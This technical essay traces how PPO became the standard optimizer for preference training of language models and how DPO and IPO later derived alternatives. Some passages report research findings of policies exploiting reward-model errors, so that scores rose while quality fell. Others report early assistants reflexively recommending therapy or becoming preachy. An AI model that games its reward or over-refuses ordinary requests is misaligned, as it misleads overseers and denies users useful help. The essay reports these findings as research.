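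In another experiment, they trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak. As the penalty weakened, labelers at first liked the summaries more. Then their ratings fell while the reward model kept predicting improvement, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. An optimizer that raises the reward faster may reach this point sooner, so a fair comparison of optimizers has to include human judgments and how far each policy has moved from the reference model.

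### WebGPT and the best of 64 answers

One OpenAI project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), compared PPO with another way of using the same reward model. The project trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser. The policy issues commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then writes an answer that refers to its quotations. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons of answers. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations.

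The rival method was best-of-n sampling. The supervised policy writes $n$ answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This requires no further training but multiplies the computation for every question by $n$. With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the supervised policy 68% of the time, and preferred a single answer from the PPO policy to one from the supervised policy 58% of the time. These rates correspond to gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 on the reward model's scale. Applying best-of-n to the PPO policy helped little more, so Nakano and colleagues left PPO out of their final models.

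WebGPT offers several explanations for why choosing the best of 64 answers (best-of-n) worked better than PPO. Making 64 attempts uses more computation than making one, and it lets the system visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. The reward model had mostly been trained on answers from supervised and best-of-n policies, so it may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO. PPO also makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from when the two are combined. PPO requires tuning as well, which best-of-n does not.

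Picking the best of $n$ independent samples moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 for 64 samples. PPO has no such limit, and in the summarization work it went well past 3.2 when the penalty was weak. This suggests that best-of-64 also has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

Best-of-n had an advantage in this comparison because it got 64 attempts per question and PPO got one. Nakano and colleagues saw some benefit from PPO when inference compute is limited. With best-of-64, a product with millions of users would have to generate 64 answers for every request, whereas PPO's extra computation is needed only once, during training. This may be why PPO appealed to a company about to release a chatbot, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

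Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between the supervised policy and PPO just by tuning the supervised policy's number of training passes and its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are. Baseline tuning therefore matters for the other papers' comparisons as well. Nakano's team had also worked on improving PPO. For example, after each full browsing episode they added 15 episodes in which the policy only wrote an answer from the same quotations, which roughly halved the number of samples that training needed.

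### InstructGPT and PPO-ptx

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions and to a 175-billion-parameter policy. They found that PPO made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but less well-behaved models.

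Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. To the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty it adds the term

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data and $c$ a fixed coefficient. This is the next-token objective again, and it rewards the policy for still finding ordinary text probable. Nothing in it depends on PPO, and a trainer could add it to REINFORCE just as well.

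The mixture reduced the performance drops on all the affected tests, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on one of them, a test of commonsense sentence completion. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests. Labelers liked the model about as much as before. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

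Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples of good behavior. The supervised model came between the prompted GPT-3 and the PPO models. These margins cost little next to pretraining:

| Stage for the 175-billion-parameter model | Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
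| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

PPO-ptx took about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. But an optimizer that needed half as much computation as PPO-ptx would have saved less than 1% of the total, including pretraining, so OpenAI had little financial reason to look for one.

The critic also added little memory. Ouyang and colleagues initialized it from a reward model, which had 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy. They chose this size partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, the 175-billion-parameter policy needed about 2,800 GB and the critic about 96 GB. The critic increased the memory for trained weights by around 3%, whereas one as large as the policy would have doubled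 it. The later complaint about PPO's memory use therefore applied much less to InstructGPT than to open-source versions whose policy and critic were the same size.

### Which deployed models used PPO

OpenAI did not use PPO to train all the instruction-following models it sold at the time of the InstructGPT paper, though readers of the paper could easily assume it did. The company's model index for researchers, which survives only in an archive, lists text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, and the smaller text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 under a method called FeedME. This was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on only those model responses that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. FeedME needs no critic or policy gradient.

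The index lists text-davinci-003 as a PPO model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, written when that model came out, likewise says that OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning for text-davinci-002 and PPO with a reward model for its successor. OpenAI (2022) announced that it had also trained ChatGPT with PPO, using the same methods as for InstructGPT apart from small differences in data collection. The company fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3.5 series on conversations that trainers had written, then repeatedly trained reward models and optimized against them with PPO.

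OpenAI was therefore using a simpler method commercially while its best-known paper on the subject described PPO. The move from FeedME to PPO suggests that the company found the extra complexity worthwhile. How much PPO contributed is unclear, because these descriptions don't establish whether text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shared the same data and starting point.

### The case for PPO

The case for PPO in this period has four premises: its updates are stable, it needs little tuning, OpenAI had the code and the experience, and noisy rewards require a critic. OpenAI made the claims about stability and tuning in 2017. The points about experience and the critic are inferences, since neither appears in the language-model papers as a reason for choosing PPO.

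Stability matters more for a language model than for a simulated robot that starts from random behavior, because a bad update can damage abilities acquired in an expensive pretraining run. Clipping helped a lot in the 2017 robot experiments, but the language-model runs had other protections, including a KL penalty, a learning rate of around 0.00001 and a policy that already wrote fluent text. None of OpenAI's preference-training papers tested whether clipping still mattered by removing it. The runs were also not always consistent. Ziegler and colleagues attributed one policy's poor results to randomness in reinforcement learning and warned that differences between runs might account for most of an apparent advantage of collecting labels during training.

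The near-default settings used in 2019 are good evidence that PPO carried over easily from games to text. But when OpenAI originally claimed that PPO was easy to tune, it was comparing PPO with other reinforcement learning algorithms. The same announcement contrasted reinforcement learning in general with supervised learning, which gives excellent results with "relatively little hyperparameter tuning". FeedME is supervised learning, and best-of-n involves no training. Compared with these alternatives, PPO's need for tuning was a disadvantage, and Nakano and colleagues listed it as one.

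The evidence for in-house experience is circumstantial but strong. Alec Radford co-wrote the PPO paper and both the 2019 and 2020 papers on language models. John Schulman, PPO's first author, co-led WebGPT, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and is listed first in the ChatGPT acknowledgments. Nakano et al. and Ouyang et al. both wrote that they were following Stiennon et al. in using PPO. A different algorithm would have required new code, new settings and another round of costly human evaluation, with no assurance of a better model. Of the four premises, in-house experience probably best explains why PPO stayed in place from one project to the next.

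The premise that training needed a critic was the least tested. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the critic should share weights with the policy, but not whether they could train without one. Ouyang and colleagues described their task as a "bandit" problem, in which the policy sees one prompt, gives one response and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. If the whole response counts as a single action, an average reward could serve as the baseline instead of the critic's estimate. Researchers later explored this possibility when they tested simpler policy-gradient methods.

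Two other reasons from 2017 no longer applied by 2020. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that could handle a changing reward, and so did Ziegler and colleagues, who retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected labels in batches, so they could train each policy against a fixed reward model. They also used a separate network for the critic, so they didn't need an algorithm that works when the policy and critic share one, which had been one of PPO's advantages over TRPO.

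### What a win over supervised fine-tuning shows

PPO-trained policies beat supervised ones in every one of OpenAI's four papers on language models. It is tempting to conclude that PPO was the best optimizer for the job, but that would require comparisons with other optimizers, and OpenAI published very few on text:

| Alternative to PPO | Published comparison by OpenAI on text, 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|
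| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | yes, in all four papers |
| Best-of-n with the same reward model | yes, in WebGPT |
| FeedME | none |
| Expert iteration, which retrains the policy on its own improved outputs | none; Ouyang and colleagues suggested trying it |
| REINFORCE, A2C or TRPO | none |

A model trained with PPO differs from a supervised fine-tuned one in its human data and objective as well as its optimizer. Comparing the two supports the claim that human comparisons and a reward model add something that demonstrations lack, but it does not show that PPO was the best optimizer, since REINFORCE might have gained as much or more from the same reward model. Only WebGPT kept the reward model fixed and changed the method of optimizing against it. PPO did worse than the other method, which used far more computation per answer.

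Ouyang and colleagues wrote that many other algorithms could train policies on their data and might give better results than PPO. They mentioned expert iteration and imitating a subset of the responses that labelers had compared. Their main claim about cost was that preference training helped their customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, which could hold for any competent optimizer.

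A proper test would have started several optimizers from the same supervised policy, with the same prompts and reward model, tuned each of them, and compared the results at equal KL divergence. Training one 6.7-billion-parameter policy took 320 GPU-days, so few teams would have run this test at full scale, but a small version was feasible from 2019. The sentiment task of Ziegler and colleagues used a 124-million-parameter model, needed no labelers and had a known optimum, so a few runs of REINFORCE could have shown whether it came closer to that optimum than PPO did after 2 million responses. None of OpenAI's papers from these years compares PPO with another policy gradient method on text.

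## How PPO spread to other laboratories and open software

Most of the laboratories that took up preference training after OpenAI adopted PPO without testing it against a simpler policy gradient method. PPO reached them through former OpenAI researchers, the settings in OpenAI's papers, and free software that implemented those settings.

### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, and Amodei had also co-written the 2020 summarization paper. At Anthropic, Amodei led the building and testing of the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and Brown led the engineering, including the design and stability of the reinforcement learning systems. Two newer colleagues, Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse, wrote the PPO code.

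Bai, Jones and colleagues published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. They wrote that they followed the approach of Stiennon and colleagues and used PPO to stabilize training. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets of choices.

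Much of the setup matches OpenAI's: a discount of 1, a clipping range of 0.2, and a score from the reward model at the end of each reply. Three things differ:

- Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. It started from models that it had trained to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers always preceded the conversation.
- It made one, two or four passes over each batch, depending on the experiment, and found that more passes usually made training more stable. This is a little surprising, since extra passes take the policy further from the one that wrote the responses.
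- It set the KL coefficient to 0.001. The divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, so the whole penalty came to less than 0.1. A reward gap of 0.1 moves the predicted chance that a human prefers one reply from 50% to only 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have done without the penalty altogether.

The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on most standard language tests after this training, without the pretraining mixture that InstructGPT had needed. Smaller models got worse. Crowdworkers preferred the best model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Early on, policies learned to answer any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy, because refusals and stock phrases easily scored well on harmlessness.

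Bai and colleagues measured how far PPO exploited the reward model by splitting the comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was fitting that model's errors. Larger reward models were less prone to this.

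They also noticed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A short argument makes this plausible. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount $\delta$. The reward changes in proportion to $\delta$, but the divergence is at its minimum of zero when $\delta=0$, so it grows only with $\delta^2$. Hence

$$\Delta r\approx a\,\delta,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx b\,\delta^2\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \Delta r\approx \frac{a}{\sqrt b}\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

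Picking the best of $N$ samples gives a curve of the same shape. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best of many samples beats the average by about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$, at a divergence of about $\log N$. Bai and colleagues remarked that, over much of training, PPO may have changed the policy much as simply selecting among its answers would have.

Much of Anthropic's improvement came from the data. About once a week, the researchers used their newest policies to collect more comparisons, retrained the reward model on those comparisons and trained new policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from this cycle to those trained on the original dataset.

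Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept PPO but changed the source of the harmlessness labels. A language model compared pairs of replies according to written principles, such as choosing the less harmful one. This produced about 183,000 comparisons, which the team combined with 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness. All the reinforcement learning runs reused the earlier paper's hyperparameters. The new policies were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, though too much training made them preachy and prone to boilerplate reassurance. The results showed that the PPO pipeline also worked with AI-written labels, which gave Anthropic one less reason to reconsider the algorithm.

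### Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers called PPO "the standard in RLHF literature" and wrote that they followed the scheme of Stiennon and colleagues. But they began with a different method, rejection sampling fine-tuning. The current model generated several answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest, using the ordinary next-token loss. WebGPT had selected among answers every time a user asked a question, but Meta did so during training, so the selection added no computation when people used the model.

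Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model as the batches arrived. Up to the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling. After that, it ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model before sampling again.

The researchers described the two methods as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling explores many answers to each prompt, whereas PPO generates one. PPO updates the policy after every batch, so each new answer reflects the previous updates, while rejection sampling draws its whole dataset from a fixed model. Repeating rejection sampling over several versions makes this second difference smaller, they noted. They otherwise gave little reason for using rejection sampling first. It needs no critic and reuses the code for supervised fine-tuning, which may have made it the natural way to start while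 the reward models were still changing.

Rejection sampling also let Meta generate answers with only its 70-billion-parameter model and train the smaller models on the ones that the reward model picked. With PPO, a small model can't learn from a large one's answers this way, because the policy gradient requires responses from the model being trained.

Rejection sampling produced much of the improvement. Meta's own reward models scored the chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness after the third version, before Meta introduced PPO. These scores may be biased toward a model trained to maximize them. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses, but the final version still won more than 60% of those comparisons. Rejection sampling also made the third version, which was trained only on samples from the second, worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best samples from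 all earlier versions fixed this.

PPO then ran for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 responses each, with a clipping range of 0.2 and one pass over each batch. A round took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a full run lasted between 18 and 37 hours. Meta's software spread the weights over many accelerators, which worked well for training but made generation about 20 times slower, until the engineers had each machine gather a complete copy of the weights before sampling.

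### Chinese models and the collapse of plain PPO

Two widely used families of Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen (up to 14 billion parameters) and Baichuan 2 (7 and 13 billion), followed in September 2023. Their reports both describe using PPO with the usual four networks. Both teams trained the critic alone for a few steps before updating the policy, so that the first policy updates would not depend on an untrained critic.

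Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance had recommended this step two months earlier in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). They studied why PPO so often failed on language models, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter policy. In their runs with a plain implementation, the loss converged and the reward kept rising, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers any better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Better signs of this failure than the reward were longer answers, growing divergence from the reference model, and unusually high probabilities for the tokens the policy generated.

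Zheng and colleagues then tried the known remedies one at a time. Normalizing and clipping the rewards delayed the collapse. Only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long, and they preferred the penalty because the bonus was very sensitive to its settings. Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines the KL penalty with normalized and clipped rewards, a pretrained critic, a limit on gradient size and InstructGPT's pretraining mixture. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred the PPO-max model's answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

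Their advice contradicts Anthropic's experience. They found a KL coefficient of 0.05 critical, whereas Anthropic had used 0.001 and doubted that the KL penalty mattered. They also found that PPO failed when they started it from a model without supervised fine-tuning, while the comparison models in *Constitutional AI* had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The two groups scaled their rewards differently, so the coefficients are not directly comparable, but the size of the reward models probably explains more of the disagreement. Anthropic's main reward models had 52 billion parameters, and its own tests had shown that larger reward models are harder to exploit, so settings that were safe there could make training fail at a university with smaller models.

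### From OpenAI's code to general libraries

OpenAI released the code for its 2019 experiments, together with human labels and trained reward models. According to the project page for OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, the company had tested this code only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and it no longer maintains it. Outside developers wrote most of the software that later groups used:

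| Library | First release | Contribution | Approximate model size for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-human-preferences (OpenAI) | 2019 | original PPO code, with labels | 124 million |
| TRL (later Hugging Face) | 2020 | PPO for models in Hugging Face's format | GPT-2 at first, 20 billion by 2023 |
| RL4LMs (Allen Institute for AI) | 2022 | several algorithms and test tasks in one package | a few hundred million |
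| trlX (CarperAI) | 2022 | training across many GPUs | 20 billion and above |
| DeepSpeed-Chat (Microsoft) | 2023 | the whole InstructGPT pipeline in one script | 13 billion on one machine, up to 175 billion on a cluster |
| OpenRLHF | 2023 | separate GPUs for the separate networks | 70 billion |

Developers made it possible to train larger models mainly by reducing memory use. TRL did this with adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a frozen model. Only the adapters need gradients and optimizer memory, and switching them off restores the reference model, so users don't need a second copy of the model. By March 2023, users could run PPO on a 20-billion-parameter model with a single 24 GB consumer GPU if they also stored the frozen weights at low precision.

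Microsoft's best-known example used a smaller critic instead. It trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs in about nine hours, with a reward model and critic of 350 million parameters each. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, a critic of that size needs less than 6 GB, while one as large as the policy would need 208 GB. DeepSpeed-Chat also switched the policy between one memory layout for generating responses and another for training, which addresses the slowdown Meta ran into.

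Jian Hu, the lead developer of OpenRLHF, pointed out that PPO needs both fast generation and fast training, which call for different optimizations (Hu, 2024). OpenRLHF therefore uses a specialized program for generation and places the networks on different groups of GPUs.

These libraries made PPO the easy choice, because a newcomer in early 2023 could start from a working PPO script but would often have had to write code to use a different optimizer. RL4LMs was an exception because it also offered A2C, TRPO and a variant of PPO. However, its developers demonstrated it on small models, for tasks such as summarization and translation, not on chatbots.

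### Reproducing OpenAI's results

Working code did not guarantee OpenAI's results. In a 2023 blog post, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 experiments on writing style. Part of the original data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar texts. The original code needed an old version of TensorFlow that did not work with newer GPUs, and it ran out of memory on most older ones. They could run it only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, a configuration available on Amazon's cloud. Using those runs as a reference, they wrote their own version, which closely matched OpenAI's learning curves.

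Some of the details Huang and colleagues had to recover look trivial. For example, OpenAI's code divides the network's raw outputs by the sampling temperature before it computes token probabilities. When they left out this step in an informal test, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance fell.

The summarization results took longer to reproduce. In 2024, more than three years after OpenAI published them, Huang and colleagues were the first to openly reproduce how those results improve with model size. They blamed the delay on the many small details that affect stability, the difficulty of judging long answers and slow training runs. They chose summarization because a bad summary is easier to recognize than a bad answer to an arbitrary instruction.

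The published recipe was also incomplete. OpenAI's paper misprints the formula for the reward model's initial weights, and only the code gives the correct one. Huang and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI had reused its prompts over a million samples and how it had scored summaries that never ended. They also warned against a common shortcut in open software, using the same token to pad short texts and to mark the end of a text. Training then ignores the end marker along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop.

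With these details in place, PPO worked well. The team used one learning rate throughout and repeated its runs with four random seeds. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies both did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Only the 1-billion-parameter policies collapsed, and their reward model had been the least accurate. Bai and colleagues had also found small policies harder to stabilize and had stopped some runs early. Groups with little hardware therefore used PPO at the model sizes where it was least reliable, and they were also least able to repeat a failed run.

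### Laboratories that used other methods

DeepMind trained two prominent systems with A2C, the actor-critic method that Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari in 2017. GopherCite, from March 2022, was a 280-billion-parameter model that supported its answers with quotations from web pages. Raters found its answers good 80% of the time on factual questions and 67% of the time on questions from the Reddit forum also used for WebGPT. Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue model, followed in September. When people tried to make it break its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time.

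Geoffrey Irving, who had also co-written the 2019 paper with Ziegler, had moved to DeepMind and co-wrote both reports. He had been as close to OpenAI's early PPO work as Amodei and Brown, but his new laboratory used A2C instead. A2C derives from A3C, which DeepMind's own researchers had published in 2016.

Like PPO, A2C has a critic, but it takes only one gradient step on each batch. PPO's clip has no effect on the first step, so PPO limited to one step per batch gives the same update as A2C if both compute the advantages in the same way. Anthropic's main comparison of model sizes used each response only once, so the clip had little effect.

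Google went further from PPO with its LaMDA dialogue model, from January 2022, which used no reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues noted that Google's team applied supervised methods to absolute ratings of responses. LaMDA generated several candidate replies, discarded those that a classifier marked as unsafe and returned the best of the rest, much as WebGPT did. In February 2024, Google released Gemma, a family of open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. It trained a reward model on human comparisons and optimized Gemma against it with a variant of REINFORCE plus a KL penalty.

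### A better algorithm or a familiar recipe

Surveys usually attribute PPO's early dominance to its merits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites PPO's ability to use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) emphasizes stability and credits InstructGPT with popularizing the method.

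Control of drift is a weak explanation for PPO's spread, because that control comes largely from the KL penalty, which works with any policy gradient method. Gemma, for example, combined the penalty with REINFORCE. PPO's own contribution to stability is the clipped loss, but it did not prevent the collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed, and they found the KL penalty to be the most important remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, Sun (2023) made the narrower claim that PPO is more stable than off-policy value-based methods, which learn to predict the value of each action from old data. This may well be right, but the realistic alternatives for these laboratories were A2C, REINFORCE and rejection sampling.

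Better evidence for PPO comes from two companies that adopted it after trying something simpler. Meta already had a competitive chat model from rejection sampling alone but still took on the extra work of PPO, and OpenAI had earlier moved from FeedME to PPO. These decisions suggest that PPO was better than training on selected answers, but not that it was better than a simpler policy gradient method.

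The evidence of copying is more direct. Anthropic and Meta both cited Stiennon and colleagues for their method and kept the clipping range of 0.2 that Schulman and colleagues had suggested after tests on simulated robots. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the reward model's raw score as the reward, but that they did so for simplicity because earlier work had. DeepMind's choice of A2C was similar, since it also used an algorithm it already knew.

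Copying a recipe that had already worked was sensible, even if an untested one might have been better, because a failed run on a 52- or 70-billion-parameter model is expensive and better data promised larger gains than a new recipe. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the cost of trial and error discouraged researchers from attempting reinforcement learning at all.

The number of adopters is weak evidence of PPO's quality because they did not choose it independently. Anthropic, Meta and the open libraries all drew on the same few OpenAI papers. Their results do show that teams outside OpenAI could use PPO to train good assistants with up to 70 billion parameters. Neither Anthropic's 2022 papers nor Meta's report on Llama 2 compares PPO with A2C or REINFORCE.

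## The argument for DPO

DPO starts from the objective that PPO maximizes in preference training. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to turn preference training into a classification problem on stored pairs of responses. If their argument holds, a trainer can reach the policy PPO aims for without reinforcement learning.

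### From the best policy to a loss

For a given prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward. The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

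$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective shows that, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

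Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula for $\pi^*$ in 2019, but they used it only to estimate how much reward PPO was missing. The formula is impractical for generating responses because computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response to the prompt.

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, each with a reference probability of 0.5. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The exponential weights are $e^2\approx7.39$ and 1, so $Z\approx4.19$ and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.88 and B a probability of 0.12. This policy scores 0.72 on the objective, compared with 0.50 for the reference model and 0.65 for a policy that always answers A. Computing rewards back from the optimal policy with $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B. Both are 0.72 below the true rewards because they lack the term $\beta\log Z$, but they still differ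 by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

That difference is all that preference training needs, because reward models predict preferences by applying $\sigma$ to it, a rule from 1952 known as the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and fitted it to the comparisons:

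$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of a separate network's score. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this substitution can represent any preferences that a reward could, because for every reward there is a policy whose scaled log-ratio matches it up to a constant for each prompt.

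At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, and training has brought the log-ratios to +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred response is then 2.7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one is 37% as likely. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.2)\approx0.60$, because the policy implies only a 55% chance that a person prefers the first response. For that chance to reach 73%, the log-ratios would have to differ by 10. Across two responses of 100 tokens each, this takes an average change of only about 5% in each token's probability.

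The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly and confidently therefore contribute little. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate into nonsense.

### What training no longer needs

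DPO removes four parts of PPO. It doesn't sample from the policy during training, because its loss is an average over stored responses. It doesn't need a separate reward model, because the policy's own log-ratio serves as the reward. With no noisy sampled reward, it doesn't need a critic to supply a baseline. It also doesn't need clipping, because the loss contains no ratio to the policy that generated the batch.

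DPO still uses the human comparisons, the reference model and $\beta$. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it needs 126 GB for its networks, half as much as full PPO. The data never change, so a trainer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the model.

Other groups were trying to simplify preference training at the same time by avoiding PPO. RRHF, from researchers at Alibaba, trained a policy to rank several responses in the same order as a reward model or human raters did, and to imitate the best one. Google's SLiC-HF used a margin loss that falls to zero once the preferred response is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one. DPO added the claim that its loss has the same optimum as the KL-regularized objective, which depends on assumptions about the preferences, the policy and the data.

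### Preferences that no finite reward can fit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that if everyone prefers response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry model fits only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then never gives B, however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty has no effect.

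Small datasets often make preferences look unanimous when they are not. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, three labels on the pair will all favor A 51% of the time, and a single label will always look unanimous.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

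IPO gives the difference between the log-ratios a finite target, and going past it raises the loss. When there are only two responses and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal differences are:

| Share of people who prefer A | Optimal difference under DPO | Optimal difference under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

In a toy experiment with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, DPO ended up always giving the response that won both its comparisons, at every tested value of $\beta$. IPO stayed closer to the reference model as $\beta$ increased.

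The objection applies to the exact optimum, which is the same for DPO and PPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves proved that DPO and reward-model training followed by KL-regularized reinforcement learning have the same optimal policy even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some finite reward fits them best. They argued that PPO does better in practice because its reward model never fits the data perfectly. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained theirs for a single pass to avoid overfitting. With an imperfect fit, the reward differences stay moderate, so the KL penalty still affects the policy.

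A DPO user can also stop training early, but then the learning rate and the number of passes over the data help determine how far the policy moves, which $\beta$ is supposed to control in the derivation.

Preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and then no reward function can reproduce them. Neither DPO nor a reward model trained for PPO solves this problem. Some methods, such as Nash-MD, give up on rewards and look for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparisons. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO becomes equivalent to Nash-MD when trained on fresh samples.

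### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others too. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that because of this limitation, DPO can make a policy worse than the one it started from, even with unlimited accurate data.

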